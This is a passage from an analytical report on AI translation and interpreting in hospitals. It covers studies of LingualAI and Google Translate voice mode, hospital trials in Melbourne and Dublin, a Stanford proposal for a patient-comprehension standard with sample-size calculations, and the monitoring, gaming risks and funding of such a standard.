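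Such studies are rare even within their own field. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, a review published in May 2026, reports that none of the work it covers tested comprehension with patients. In a review of AI tools meant to improve health literacy, described by DCU (Dublin City University) in December 2025, only one study used an established measure to check whether people's health literacy had improved.

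Ayre and colleagues also cite figures that would help a regulator set a realistic pass mark. Across many studies, only 58% of emergency patients correctly recalled written discharge advice, and 47% recalled spoken advice. A translation standard that required nearly every reader to answer correctly would therefore demand more than ordinary discharge instructions achieve. It would make more sense to compare readers of the translation with similar readers of the original. (The proposal for a patient-comprehension standard, and how many readers it would need, comes in a later section.)

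### Teach-back

Hospitals can also check comprehension one patient at a time. In teach-back, the clinician explains the instructions and asks the patient to repeat them in their own words. If the patient gets something wrong, the clinician explains it differently and asks again.

*Enhancing Patient Understanding of Hospitalization and Post-Discharge Needs*, a 2025 quality-improvement study, combined teach-back with a spoken explanation and a one-page summary at a fifth-grade reading level. The study wasn't about translation. Before the change, only 41% of patients fully understood the information about their medicines. Afterwards, patients recalled more about why they had been in hospital, what had been done, which medicines had changed and what came next, and doctors corrected misunderstandings on the spot. The study can't show how much of the improvement came from teach-back, or how much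 patients remembered once they got home.

Teach-back could still catch translation errors, because it tests what the patient believes, whatever the cause. If a patient who has read the faulty Russian sheet says "I keep taking the kidney medicine," a doctor who knows no Russian can spot the mistake as long as an interpreter is on the line. At the prices Haynes found in California, five extra minutes with a phone interpreter would cost $10 to $25, much less than a written translation. Nobody seems to have tested teach-back on machine-translated instructions, and under the federal rule it would not count as a translator's review. It would also miss anything the doctor didn't ask about, and the patient would still take the faulty sheet home unless someone corrected it. It isn't available to patients whose language no phone service covers.

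## Tests of AI interpreting in spoken consultations

Teach-back, like most of a consultation, requires interpreting speech, and hospitals have begun testing software for that too. Two studies from 2026 compared such software with human interpreters. In Spanish, a purpose-built app conveyed meaning and medical terms nearly as well as certified interpreters, although it sounded much worse. Google Translate's voice mode made a clinically significant error in a third of the passages it translated, mostly in less common languages. Neither study took place in live consultations. Hospitals in Melbourne and Dublin have tried AI interpreting with real patients but don't appear to have published accuracy results.

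### Why speech is a separate case

A translator can correct a discharge sheet before the patient reads it, but in a conversation the patient hears each sentence as soon as the software produces it, so any correction comes after the patient has heard the mistake. The federal rule fits conversations poorly because it defines machine translation in terms of text, though HHS also applies it to speech. Most of the evidence is also about documents, according to *Beyond translation*.

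An interpreter who listens to a whole conversation in order to interrupt when the software goes wrong could interpret it instead. Supervision saves labour only if one person follows several conversations at once, and that person would then miss some errors. The practical choice for speech is therefore often between a human interpreter and software that has passed a test in advance, so a performance-based standard matters more for speech than for documents, where human review is a workable alternative.

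Speech software can also fail in more ways, because it typically turns the speech into text, translates the text and reads the translation aloud. Background noise, an accent or a half-finished sentence can produce the wrong English words, and the error remains even if the software translates those words accurately. If it recognises 97% of sentences correctly and translates 97% of those correctly, about 6% of sentences reach the patient with an error, twice as many as if only one step were fallible.

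### The LingualAI test

The University of Texas Health Science Center at Houston developed an interpreting app called LingualAI and tested it against certified medical interpreters. *Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used three scripted visits to an ear, nose and throat clinic, with 18 English lines for the clinician and 15 Spanish lines for the patient. Native speakers recorded the lines, and the app and two interpreters each translated them. Nine bilingual clinicians then scored the recorded translations from 1 to 5 without being told which came from the app.

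The team fixed a noninferiority margin of 0.30 points in advance, so a pass required the largest plausible shortfall to be smaller than that.

| Measure | Average shortfall | Largest plausible shortfall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | 0.07 | 0.18 | Pass |
| Meaning | 0.13 | 0.23 | Pass |
| Completeness | 0.14 | 0.25 | Pass |
| Vocabulary | 0.18 | 0.32 | Fail |
| Grammar | 0.21 | 0.34 | Fail |
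| Cultural appropriateness | 0.39 | 0.64 | Fail |
| Pacing | 0.40 | 0.55 | Fail |
| Clarity | 0.50 | 0.72 | Fail |
| Overall quality | 0.58 | 0.81 | Fail |
| Rhythm and intonation | 0.59 | 0.81 | Fail |
| Confidence in clinical use | 0.61 | 0.84 | Fail |
| Fluency | 1.13 | 1.49 | Fail |

The app passed on the three measures most closely related to safety, which is encouraging. On these scripts, a patient would have received nearly the same information from the app as from an interpreter. Most of the remaining errors were in delivery, such as the synthetic voice pausing in the wrong places in "Are you still doing the Budesonide irrigations?" But delivery can affect safety too, because a patient may not understand a correct sentence if it is spoken badly.

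It is unclear whether LingualAI passed its test overall, because the paper is inconsistent about which measures were primary. The abstract lists clarity as one of three primary measures, of which the app passed two. The methods section lists only two primary measures, both of which the app passed, and groups clarity with the voice-related measures.

The results also depend on the margin. When the team applied the 0.20 margin used at Seattle Children's to the first two scripts, only terminology passed. The team says it chose 0.30 partly because the bilingual clinicians thought a drop of that size would begin to alter their clinical confidence. That is an odd reason, because a noninferiority margin is meant to be a difference too small to matter.

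The raters agreed only modestly (0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They had not practised together beforehand, and their number fell from eight for the first script to four for the third, partly because of fatigue. Singh and colleagues argue that the raters may have recognised the synthetic voice and marked it down, which would make the passes more convincing. However, tired raters who give nearly everything a 5 make it easier for weaker software to pass. The calculation used 38 paired scores from only nine people, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the table shows.

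If the app had reversed one instruction and the raters had scored that line 1 instead of 5, the app's average score over the 33 lines would have fallen by only 0.12. Singh and colleagues describe the kinds of error they heard but don't count the dangerous ones. Even if there were none, 33 lines are too few to rule out a true rate of nearly 9%. A much lower rate would still matter, because with one dangerous error per 100 lines, a 60-line consultation would have a 45% chance of containing at least one.

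The test also left out real patients, interruptions, background noise and every language except Spanish. Singh and colleagues propose that the app handle routine exchanges and call an interpreter for high-stakes decisions, emotional conversations, ambiguous terms or whenever someone asks for one. Some of these triggers depend on the software detecting its own uncertainty, and the study didn't test whether it can.

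Singh and colleagues estimate that ten minutes of LingualAI costs three or four cents, compared with $6.90 to $10.60 for an interpreter by phone or video. The app took an average of 9.7 seconds to deliver each message, which the team considers a normal conversational pause. That seems optimistic, since 40 messages would add more than six minutes of waiting.

### Google Translate's voice mode

Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026), in *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, took 14 passages of doctors' speech from recordings of outpatient visits. The passages averaged 78.5 words and kept the hesitations and "ums". In early 2026 an investigator read each passage into an iPhone, and Google Translate translated it into six languages. One interpreter per language translated the same passages from the original recordings.

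Professional translators then translated all the results back into English. Researchers compared these with the originals, and a clinician who didn't know which language was involved or who had translated each passage decided which errors were clinically significant.

| Language | Google Translate: passages with a clinically significant error | Interpreter: passages with a clinically significant error |
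|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Vietnamese | 2 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Amharic | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Arabic | 5 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Swahili | 7 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Burmese | 8 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| All | 28 of 84 (33.3%) | 4 of 84 (4.8%) |

One instruction, "Every morning even if you don't have a headache", became "If you don't have a headache every morning". A patient who heard that might take a daily medicine only on some days. An explanation that autoimmune disease means the body attacking itself became a remark about "self-prevention". The clinician was somewhat lenient, and accepted "swelling" for "cyst" because a cyst looks and feels like a swelling.

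The overall difference is too large to be due to chance, even though the study is small. The abstract and the results section give different test statistics, but only those in the results section fit the counts. Those statistics imply that interpreters made clinically significant errors only in passages that the app also got wrong in the same language, so some passages were evidently hard for both.

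A weakness in the scoring could have affected the size of the gap. Two researchers agreed well on 20 practice passages, then one reviewed the app's translations and the other reviewed the interpreters'. The clinician saw only the passages the researchers had marked as wrong. If the researcher reviewing the app was stricter, the app would look worse than it was. Back-translation could also have introduced errors, though it should have affected both sides.

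The Amharic interpreter did little better than the app on clinical errors and worse on language errors, which were counted separately, with nine faulty passages to the app's six. One interpreter's results are almost no evidence about Amharic interpreters in general, but they do show that the label "qualified" covers a wide range. The study's interpreters had taken four-week courses and worked locally, and none held national certification. A hospital that sets a standard for software could reasonably give its interpreters the same test.

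### Why the results differ

Of Google Translate's 28 faulty passages, 24 were in Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili, which Singh and colleagues didn't test. In Spanish, the only language in both studies, Google Translate got two of 14 passages wrong. With so few passages, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 40%, so the two studies don't really contradict each other in Spanish.

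The scoring could account for much of the remaining difference, because the same error rate can look much worse when researchers count faulty passages than when they average scores. A typical passage in the Google study was as long as about five 15-word sentences. If the software gets 3% of sentences seriously wrong, about 14% of passages will contain at least one such error, which matches the Spanish result. In the LingualAI test, 3% would be one line in 33. As calculated above, that would lower the average score by 0.12 points, which is close to LingualAI's actual shortfall of 0.13 on meaning and well below the margin. Slight flaws in many lines could equally have produced that shortfall, so LingualAI may have made no serious errors.

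The material differed too. LingualAI translated short, tidy lines such as "The swelling should go down over the next few weeks." Google Translate had to translate a sentence of more than 100 words in which a doctor thought aloud about cysts, clots, infection and swelling. But Google Translate had an easier job with speech recognition, which the study barely tested because an investigator read the passages aloud instead of the doctors. A busy clinic could be harder for both apps.

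The tools may also differ in quality. LingualAI corrects the transcribed speech using a medical vocabulary and the earlier conversation, while Feinberg and colleagues describe software like Google Translate as working mainly one sentence at a time. The correction step plausibly helps, but measuring how much would require running both apps on the same recordings and scoring them the same way. An earlier study that Singh and colleagues cite found that none of three commercial apps was suitable for safe two-way conversation between clinicians and patients.

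### Hospital trials in Melbourne and Dublin

Monash Health, a public health service in Melbourne, is testing an interpreting tool it is developing with Heidi, which sells AI software to clinicians. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals* that the tool initially covers ten commonly spoken languages and that staff are trying it in real consultations and on wards. About 45% of Monash's patients speak a language other than English at home, though many presumably speak English well enough not to need the tool.

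Monash Health's *Partnering to develop and rollout world-leading AI language translation tool in hospitals* presents the tool as a way to make care more accessible and equitable. The tool is for everyday communication, and the main safeguard is that professional interpreters remain available, especially for complex care and sensitive conversations. According to a conference abstract by Jedwab, Plecic and Yap (2026), *Co-designing an AI-supported interpreting & translation application*, the hospital's team will assess usability and accuracy in outpatient appointments. Lagonsin mentions no accuracy threshold, and there were no results when the trial was announced in June 2026.

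Usability is a poor guide to accuracy. Feinberg and colleagues cite research on voice translation in live consultations, where health professionals said they achieved their goals more than 80% of the time but were satisfied with the communication only 54% of the time. A doctor who can't understand the translation may be satisfied with a conversation that was mistranslated. To measure accuracy, Monash would have to record some consultations, with the patients' consent, and have interpreters check the recordings.

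The main public account of the Dublin trial is Emerson's *Lost in translation* (2026), a column in the Irish Times of 3 December. Neither the hospital nor researchers seem to have published an evaluation. Emerson calls the trial a good news story and suggests that AI translation that works in an emergency department can work almost anywhere. This is doubtful because, although an emergency department is noisy and rushed, questions like "Where does it hurt?" are easier to translate than a discussion of whether to stop cancer treatment.

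In July 2026, St James's Hospital in Dublin asked IT companies to quote for a translation system, according to *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times* (Mc Donagh, 2026). Staff would use it when they urgently needed to make themselves understood and in short appointments with quick questions about medical history. The hospital required the system to be easy to use, comply with European privacy law and translate well "in a medical context". Mc Donagh reports no test or pass mark for the translation, and it isn't clear whether the emergency trial resulted from this request.

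St James's booked interpreters 9,382 times in 2025. The five most common languages, Ukrainian, Russian, Romanian, Portuguese and Polish, made up 70% of the bookings, so the hospital could cover most of its demand by testing a system thoroughly in just those five. But the list of remaining languages can be long. Tallaght University Hospital, in the same city, needed interpreters for 64 languages over 17 months.

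Irish hospitals were using translation apps before these trials. *Breaking the language barrier*, an article about Tallaght, says that Ireland has no national standards for healthcare interpreting and that staff often rely on relatives or tools like Google Translate. Medical Independent's *Study highlights impact of language barriers in ophthalmology care* (2025) reports that an eye department in Limerick used apps in 87.5% of emergency cases. The study had only 49 patients, and apps accounted for about 18 of the interactions, so the percentage must represent seven of eight emergencies or 14 of 16. Professional interpreters gave the best results, but a patient with a sudden eye injury can't always wait for one.

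### Whether AI interpreting lowers the standard of care

In *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, Lopez Vera (2026) argues that routinely replacing interpreters with AI would normalize a lower standard of care for patients who prefer another language. English speakers would still talk directly to their doctors, while other patients would depend on a system that makes more mistakes than a professional interpreter. The mistakes would most affect speakers of languages with little training data, as they did in the study by Feinberg and colleagues.

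The argument is partly about what interpreters do besides translating. In Lopez Vera's hypothetical example, a patient uses an idiom for chest tightness. The software translates it literally as "discomfort" rather than "pressure", and the doctor decides that no further tests are needed. An interpreter would have asked what the patient meant. The software usually gives no sign that a translation might be wrong, so the doctor has no reason to ask. This is a problem for Singh and colleagues' plan, in which the app calls an interpreter when its confidence in a translation is low.

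Lopez Vera also worries about privacy, because many systems send speech to outside servers and patients may not know where it goes. Software could meet every accuracy standard and still have this problem.

The usual argument for AI interpreting is that many patients now get no interpreter. Gutman and colleagues found this in 31% of the discharge conversations they studied. Other conversations seem too short to justify calling an interpreter. Carers interviewed for *Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services* could imagine using AI for quick questions, or on evenings and weekends when interpreters seemed harder to reach. One Russian speaker would use it to talk to the nurses.

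This reply doesn't refute Lopez Vera, who explicitly leaves aside whether AI is better than no interpreter and accepts it as a supplement when none is available. The two positions conflict only if software introduced for conversations without an interpreter is later used in those that interpreters now cover. That could easily happen, because ten minutes of AI interpreting costs a few cents.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 discharge conversations, 310 of them without an interpreter, and software improves those 310. If replacing an interpreter with software does as much harm as adding software to a conversation that had no interpreter does good, then moving another 310 conversations from interpreters to software would cancel the gains. If each replacement does three times as much harm, moving about 103 would cancel them. (These ratios are invented, and neither study measured them.) A hospital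 could guard against this by recording, for each AI conversation, whether staff had tried to reach an interpreter, and by checking that the number of conversations with an interpreter did not fall.

Lopez Vera also wants regulators and accrediting bodies to set minimum standards for certifying these tools and to require independent audits, particularly for consent and other high-stakes conversations. A performance-based standard would need both. So far, LingualAI's developers have run its test, and Monash Health is evaluating a tool it is helping to build.

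## The proposal for a patient-comprehension standard

In February 2026, a month before the eight-language test appeared, Anyaegbuna and eight other Stanford researchers proposed a performance-based standard for AI translation. A tool would pass if patients understood its translations about as well as those of certified human translators. Most studies so far have not measured this. The result would depend heavily on the questions, the readers and the margin allowed. On fairly ordinary assumptions, testing one tool in one language would take about 2,000 readers, which is feasible in Spanish but probably impossible in Khmu.

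### What the Stanford researchers propose

The paper's title appears to be *AI Translation in Healthcare: An Urgent Call For Evidence-Informed Policy Frameworks*, which is the headline of a news item from the Stanford Division of Computational Medicine (2026). *Why Medical AI Translation Validation Should be Different*, an article by Slator, a company that covers the translation industry, describes the paper's main parts.

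The researchers want to judge translations by "patient comprehension and safety" as well as linguistic accuracy. They argue that a flawless translation can still fail if its vocabulary is too hard for the patient or it misses important cultural context. They would test whether someone who has read the discharge instructions can identify the safe action. Their "Universal Patient Comprehension Standard" requires comprehension with the AI tool to be noninferior to comprehension with certified human translation. The threshold would be stricter for the most dangerous content, such as instructions for medicines that can kill.

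The amount of evidence a tool needs would depend on the language and the use. For a well-documented combination of tool and language, such as GPT-4o in Spanish, hospitals could skip the initial study and spend their money on monitoring. For new uses, high-risk uses and languages with little digital text, an independent organisation would have to run a prospective study before any hospital used the tool with patients. A public database modelled on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of clinical trials, would list all these studies so that small and rural hospitals could rely on them instead of doing their own.

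Besides saving work, the register would make it harder for companies to hide failed trials. Suppose a poor tool has a 2.5% chance of passing any one trial by luck. If a company runs ten trials and publishes only the best, there is a 22% chance that at least one will pass. If all ten are in the register, anyone can see the failures.

The exemption for Spanish is harder to defend. GPT-4o's good record in Spanish comes from translators' ratings, as in the study by Ray and colleagues, and the proposal's main argument is that such ratings are not enough. The small pilot that tested what Spanish-speaking emergency patients understood used a different model. Many hospitals will also have moved to newer models, and it is unclear whether GPT-4o's record would count for its successors. A Spanish chemotherapy sheet would be both a well-documented combination of language and model and a high-risk use,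 so the rule would have to specify which classification takes precedence.

### Whether it would replace human review

Slator does not report whether a tool that passed would still need a human reviewer. The test's design suggests that it would not, because it compares the tool's own output with a translator's. That comparison is of limited use if a translator will correct the output anyway.

The researchers' other work is more cautious. In their March paper, Anyaegbuna and colleagues wanted evidence on clinical outcomes as well as comprehension before anyone relaxed the review requirement. Ivan Lopez, who co-wrote the February proposal, advised hospitals in 2025 to leave the final version to translators.

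Under current law, the standard could only add to human review. A hospital could choose a tool that had passed, but a qualified translator would still have to check every critical document until HHS amended the rule. If HHS exempted tools that passed, the standard would replace review for the languages and documents tested and leave it in place for everything else. Even without an exemption, the results would help hospitals decide which drafts are worth giving to a translator to correct.

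UC San Diego asked for a similar change in its response to the White House's AI Action Plan. It recommended lifting the restrictions on AI translation in phases as the tools improve. That would require a way to decide when a tool is good enough for the next phase, and a comprehension standard is one option.

### The questions, documents and readers

Lopez and colleagues describe a test that a regulator could adopt. A clinician picks five key points from the English discharge summary and turns them into open-ended questions, each with a model answer taken from the English. A patient representative reads the translation and answers the questions, and an evaluator grades the answers.

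The regulator would then have to define "understanding". If readers get each question on a five-question test right 80% of the time and their answers are independent, only about 33% of them get all five right. The same translation could therefore score 80% or 33%, depending on whether the standard counts correct answers or readers who get every answer right.

An average over the five questions can also hide a serious failure. If the machine translation matched the professional one on four questions and did 25 points worse on the question about the dose, the average gap would be only 5 points. The stricter thresholds in the Stanford proposal would catch this only if there were a separate margin for the questions where a misunderstanding is dangerous.

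Asking patients whether they understood is an unreliable test, though it would be much cheaper. Mehandru and colleagues point out that limited health literacy and complicated discharge plans can lead patients to overestimate how much they understand. Many patients also hesitate to correct a clinician or ask for clarification, according to the Language Interaction Lab (2026), a research group that studied the barriers patients with LEP face in using health technology.

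The choice of documents matters as much as the number of readers. If 1,000 people read the same vaccine leaflet, the trial tests only whether that leaflet is clear. Suppose instead that the readers are spread evenly over 50 discharge sheets, and a reversed dose in one sheet misleads the 80% of its readers who would otherwise have understood it. The average falls by only 1.6 points, so the tool could still pass with a 5-point margin. A comprehension standard therefore needs a separate line-by-line check for critical errors.

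That check needs a definition of a critical error. CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, described a study of AI-generated discharge instructions in which clinicians distinguished style problems and ambiguous wording from errors that could plausibly change what a patient does or compromise safety. Hospitals now set their own definitions, so a federal rule would have to impose a single one.

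A pass in "Spanish" is also vague. The Language Interaction Lab found that the label covers dialects and Indigenous languages that interpreters can't translate between. An approval could name the groups of readers in the trial, but the trial would need separate readers for each group that needs its own result.

Many of the patients in that research could not read in any language. A written test leaves them out, as the London trial did by recruiting only people who could read Bengali. A tool could pass such a test and still be useless to these patients, who would need a recording or a video. Anyaegbuna and colleagues suggest testing AI on both formats, and on producing text at a chosen reading level.

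Recruitment could also skew the results. According to the Language Interaction Lab, immigrants and their relatives are wary of systems that might expose their data, and many prefer methods that leave little record. A trial that collects names and immigration-related details would tend to lose these people, so the organisers should record as little as they can.

### Professional translation or the English sheet

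The Stanford researchers compare AI with certified human translation, and fairness is a good reason to do so. Patients with LEP have a legal right to accurate language help, so AI should be judged against the service they are owed. If it were compared with an English sheet, the standard would be lowest for the patients whom hospitals had served worst. A translation that half its readers misunderstood could pass because even fewer people understood the English.

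However, most of these patients don't get a professional translation. Farrell reports that even after a successful project at UCSF's hospitals, only 21% received discharge instructions in their own language. Suppose an AI translation is 7 points worse than a professional's but 30 points better than the English sheet. It would fail the Stanford test under a 5-point margin, and the patients would keep receiving instructions in English.

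The case for human interpreters also relies partly on this kind of comparison. The National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC, 2025) lists fewer medical errors among the benefits of high-quality language services, "when compared to ad hoc or no interpreters". Nobody objects that this baseline is too low, because it is what would otherwise happen.

The right comparison depends on whether a hospital can get a translator in time. If it can, replacing the translator with software is fair to the patient only if the software is about as good. If it can't, it matters more whether the software's output is better than an English sheet and a phone interpreter. A rule could set a pass mark for each situation. A tool that was better than the sheet and interpreter but worse than professional translation would be allowed only after the hospital had tried and failed to find a translator. Hospitals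 might then stop trying very hard, so they would have to record each attempt.

A single trial could make both comparisons by giving a third group of readers the English sheet and an interpreter. This group can be small because the expected difference is large. If, hypothetically, 80% understand the machine translation and 50% understand the interpreted English, about 36 readers in each group are enough to show a difference. The trial should use volunteers, or give patients in the third group a translation straight after the test, so that it doesn't deny patients a translation they need.

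The third group would also guard against a repeat of the London result, in which Hibbs and colleagues found that only 15.7% of readers understood the aim of treatment. If people who read the professional translation do no better than those who read the English sheet, the test can't distinguish a useful translation from a useless one, and the organisers should discard the result.

The quality of professional translation varies. In the Boston experiment, raters scored edited AI drafts higher than professional translations in Armenian. The trial could use translations that a second translator has checked, so that a tool is not approved for matching hasty work. Each new tool should also be compared with human translation rather than with the last approved tool. Otherwise, three successive tools could each lose almost 5 points, leaving patients nearly 15 points worse off.

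### How many readers and documents a trial needs

Suppose a share *p* of readers understand the professional translation, and the machine translation is truly just as good. The number of readers needed in each group is approximately

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²,

where *d* is the margin. The 1.96 limits the chance of passing a tool that is worse by the full margin to 2.5%. The 0.84 gives a tool that really is as good an 80% chance of passing.

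With *p* at 80% and a margin of 5 points, *n* is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 7.84 / 0.0025, or about 1,000. Doubling the margin cuts *n* to a quarter.

| Share who understand the professional translation | Margin | Readers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 points | 250 |
| 80% | 5 points | 1,000 |
| 80% | 2 points | 6,300 |
| 50% | 5 points | 1,600 |
| 95% | 2 points | 1,900 |

The stricter thresholds for dangerous content therefore require many readers. A 2-point margin on a question about a dose requires 1,900 readers per group even if 95% understand the professional version, and more than three times as many if 80% do.

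Real readers may well do worse than 80%. *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients’ Medical Comprehension* cites estimates that as many as 78% of patients misunderstand something important about their care or discharge advice. About half of patients taking several medicines misread at least one dosage instruction. Most of these patients weren't reading translations. A regulator should run a small pilot in each language before setting the margin, because a 5-point drop is modest if 80% of readers would otherwise understand, but if only 15% would, it is a third of them.

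The number of readers needed also depends on how good the tool is. If it is 2 points worse than the professionals, an acceptable shortfall under a 5-point margin, the trial needs about 2,900 readers per group for the tool to have an 80% chance of passing. If it is 2 points better, about 490 are enough. A company confident in its software can run a smaller trial, while one that expects to pass narrowly has to pay for a much larger one, which seems a reasonable incentive.

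The regulator needs a large sample of documents to show that critical errors are rare. If translators find no critical error in 300 documents, the regulator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the system's documents contain one, because a system with a 1% rate would produce 300 documents without a critical error only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

But allowing no errors in 300 documents would fail some good systems. A tool that makes a critical error in one document per 1,000, a tenth of the 1% limit, would have a 26% chance of failing. The regulator could instead test about 475 documents and allow one error. That would give the same assurance about the 1% limit, and this tool would pass 92% of the time.

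The 1% limit may be unrealistic. The professional Spanish translators at Seattle Children's made a clinically important error in 12% of sheets, so they would have failed if those errors counted as critical. A regulator could define critical errors more narrowly, or require the tool to be noninferior to professionals on error rates too. Testing for noninferiority would take about 660 documents each from the tool and the professionals, assuming a professional error rate of 12% and a margin of 5 percentage points.

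### Testing once or reviewing every document

Testing requires bilingual people once per system, while human review requires them for every document. Testing saves their time only if the approved system translates enough documents.

Brewster and colleagues found that a translator needs 7.1 minutes on average to correct a short discharge sheet. If two translators each spend that long on each of 300 test documents, the error check takes 71 hours, as much work as reviewing 600 sheets for patients.

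The comprehension trial takes far more bilingual staff time. If each of 2,000 readers needs half an hour with a bilingual interviewer, the interviews take 1,000 hours, about the time it takes to review 8,500 sheets. The two tests together take as much bilingual staff time as reviewing roughly 9,000 sheets.

Hospitals that together discharge 1,000 Armenian speakers a month would recruit enough patients for the trial in nine months. For a language with 50 discharges a month in the whole country, recruitment would take 15 years, and the software would be obsolete long before then. The country may not even have the required 2,000 adults who read that language and are willing to take part. The Stanford proposal requires the most rigorous studies for these languages. That is reasonable because the software is least reliable in them, but patients could wait indefinitely for a trial that nobody can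 run.

This comparison is a little unfair to testing, because an interviewer doesn't have to be a qualified translator. A trained bilingual student can read out questions and write down answers. With testing, a translator also doesn't have to be reachable at two in the morning.

Regulators could reduce the number of readers needed by testing several tools at once against the same professional translations. With 1,000 readers per group, testing five tools in separate trials would take 10,000 people, while one trial with a shared comparison group would take 6,000. For the smallest languages, regulators could accept a 10-point margin and 500 readers, or require only the error check and the small comparison with English. This evidence would be weaker, but still more than exists now for Hmong or Cape Verdean Creole.

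### Monitoring and model updates

A trial shows how one version of a tool performed on one set of documents. Monitoring has to establish whether the tool still performs that well, and the Stanford proposal relies on monitoring alone for the well-documented combinations.

Lopez and colleagues propose the most detailed monitoring plan. A hospital would first run the tool on old documents, where mistakes can't hurt anyone. It would then try the tool with one common language or document type for a short period, such as two weeks, and expand only if the results were good. For every translation, the hospital would log the model used, the model's draft, the final version, the language, the document type, any harmful output and the editing time. It would also track how long patients wait, how many receive instructions in their own language, and how many return to hospital or die.

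Part of the plan works only if translators keep reviewing drafts. The automated scores that Lopez and colleagues recommend include BLEU, which compares the draft with the final text a human has approved, and chrF++, which also needs a human translation for comparison. A hospital that dropped review would no longer have an approved version, so it would have to pay translators to produce one for a sample of documents, or rely on scores that need no reference translation but are less well tested in small languages.

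Under the proposal, software would choose a monthly sample of documents that differ from one another. This is a good way to find unusual mistakes, but the sample would contain too many odd documents to give a fair estimate of the error rate, so a regulator would want a random sample as well.

When samples are small, a hospital has to trade faster detection of problems against more false alarms. Suppose translators check 30 random sheets a month, and an update raises the rate of critical errors from 1% to 5%. If the hospital investigates after any critical error, it has a 79% chance of noticing the change in the first month, but it would also investigate in 26% of months when nothing had changed. If it waits for two errors in a month, false alarms drop to 4% of months, but the chance of noticing the change in the first month drops to 45%. At the 5% rate, a hospital sending out 1,000 sheets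 a month would give about 50 patients a sheet with a critical error in that first month.

Updates are the most likely cause of such a change. Anyaegbuna and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot of late 2025 and call for repeated testing as models change. Lopez and colleagues would repeat the test on old documents whenever a hospital changes the model, and repeat the live trial after a significant update. Neither paper defines "significant". Since a developer can alter a model without changing its name, the approval would have to apply to one fixed version, and the contract would have to require the company to announce every change.

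Repeating a 2,000-reader trial for each version isn't feasible if versions change every few months. A less demanding rule would require the 300-document error check for every new version, and a new comprehension trial only when that check or a small group of readers found a difference. The 71 hours of checking per update would be easy to arrange for Spanish, but might not be possible for a language with only two or three qualified translators in the country. Patients who speak that language would then be left with an old version or none.

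### How performance standards fail

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and the political scientist David Lazer argue that performance standards work best when a regulator can measure the result it cares about. They suggest that regulators require each firm to plan for its own risks when results are hard to assess and firms differ too much for one prescribed method. Food-safety rules, for example, require factories to identify where contamination could occur and control it.

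The result that matters most for translation is whether patients come to harm at home, but this is very hard to measure. A patient who takes the wrong dose may never learn that the translation was at fault, and the hospital may never hear about the error. Readmissions are easier to count, but they have many causes, and a trial would need about 6,000 patients per group to detect a fall in the readmission rate from 20% to 18%. Patient comprehension is a compromise because it is much easier to measure than harm and more closely related to harm than a translator's rating is.

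By Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning, Lopez and colleagues' monitoring plan may suit hospitals better than a pass mark alone, because it makes each hospital look for its own failures. But a hospital can have an excellent plan and never act on it.

*The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) discusses another failure, in which firms work towards the test and neglect its purpose. In the notorious example, Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised an official emissions test and switched on the full pollution controls only then. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

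A translation company could cheat less openly. If it knew the test documents, it could train its model on them, and the model would do well on those and no better on anything else. A comprehension score could also mislead an honest company, because the easiest way to make a text more understandable is to leave out the difficult parts. A sheet cut to five short sentences could score higher than a complete professional translation on five questions while omitting the warning about a rare but fatal side effect.

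Regulators could make this harder. The testers could draw the documents from hospital files after the company had submitted the final version of its tool, keep them secret, and write the questions without the company's involvement. The line-by-line check should count omissions as errors. Random checks on sheets that patients actually received would show whether the tool performed as well in use as it did in the trial.

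Lopez and colleagues propose a shared collection of anonymised clinical documents with approved translations, including a set reserved for testing. Hospitals would keep adding new notes, which would help keep the test fresh. The project would also release training documents to developers, so its managers would have to keep these strictly separate from the test set.

### Who would pay

The Stanford researchers want independent organisations to run the studies, but Slator doesn't report who would fund them. The London trial paid about $25 per session. At $25 a reader, vouchers for a trial with 2,000 people would cost $50,000, not including pay for interviewers and translators.

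A company selling Spanish translation to hundreds of hospitals could easily afford the testing, and a regulator could collect the money as a fee so that the company didn't choose its own tester. No company would recover the cost of testing Khmu translation. Someone else, most plausibly the federal government or a group of states, would have to pay for testing in less common languages. Otherwise, the standard would mostly produce approvals for languages that already have translators.

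Hospitals would have to pay for monitoring from their operating budgets because, as Lopez and colleagues note, insurers don't reimburse them for using language models. The paper suggests that small hospitals share computing costs, and argues that better translation could pay for itself by reducing long stays and readmissions. Those savings are plausible but unproven for AI translation.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, already checks whether they provide accurate and timely language services. Lopez and colleagues want it to examine AI translation in the same way. They also want HHS to set different standards for different languages instead of a single national one, and to give guidance on reporting critical errors. These reports would be especially useful if hospitals using the same tool could read each other's reports, since a mistake that each hospital rarely sees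 may happen often nationally.

### What translators, patients and researchers want

Organisations of translators and patients don't appear to have responded publicly to the Stanford proposal, so their general statements about language services are the only guide to their likely positions. NCIHC argues that high-quality language services help patients understand and follow treatment and discharge instructions. It would presumably welcome comprehension as a measure, though not necessarily a rule that let software replace its members. The Stanford researchers could also build on NCIHC's evidence, which treats comprehension as a result that good language services can change.

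*Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services* calls for policy to elevate the role of human interpreters and translators, and for patients and caregivers to help decide which services they get. A pass mark doesn't give patients that choice. Even if a tool is noninferior on average, a particular patient may prefer to wait for a human translation of a cancer diagnosis, and a rule could preserve that option. The paper also mentions a task force, Stakeholders Advocating for Fair and Ethical AI in Interpreting, which is working on guidance.

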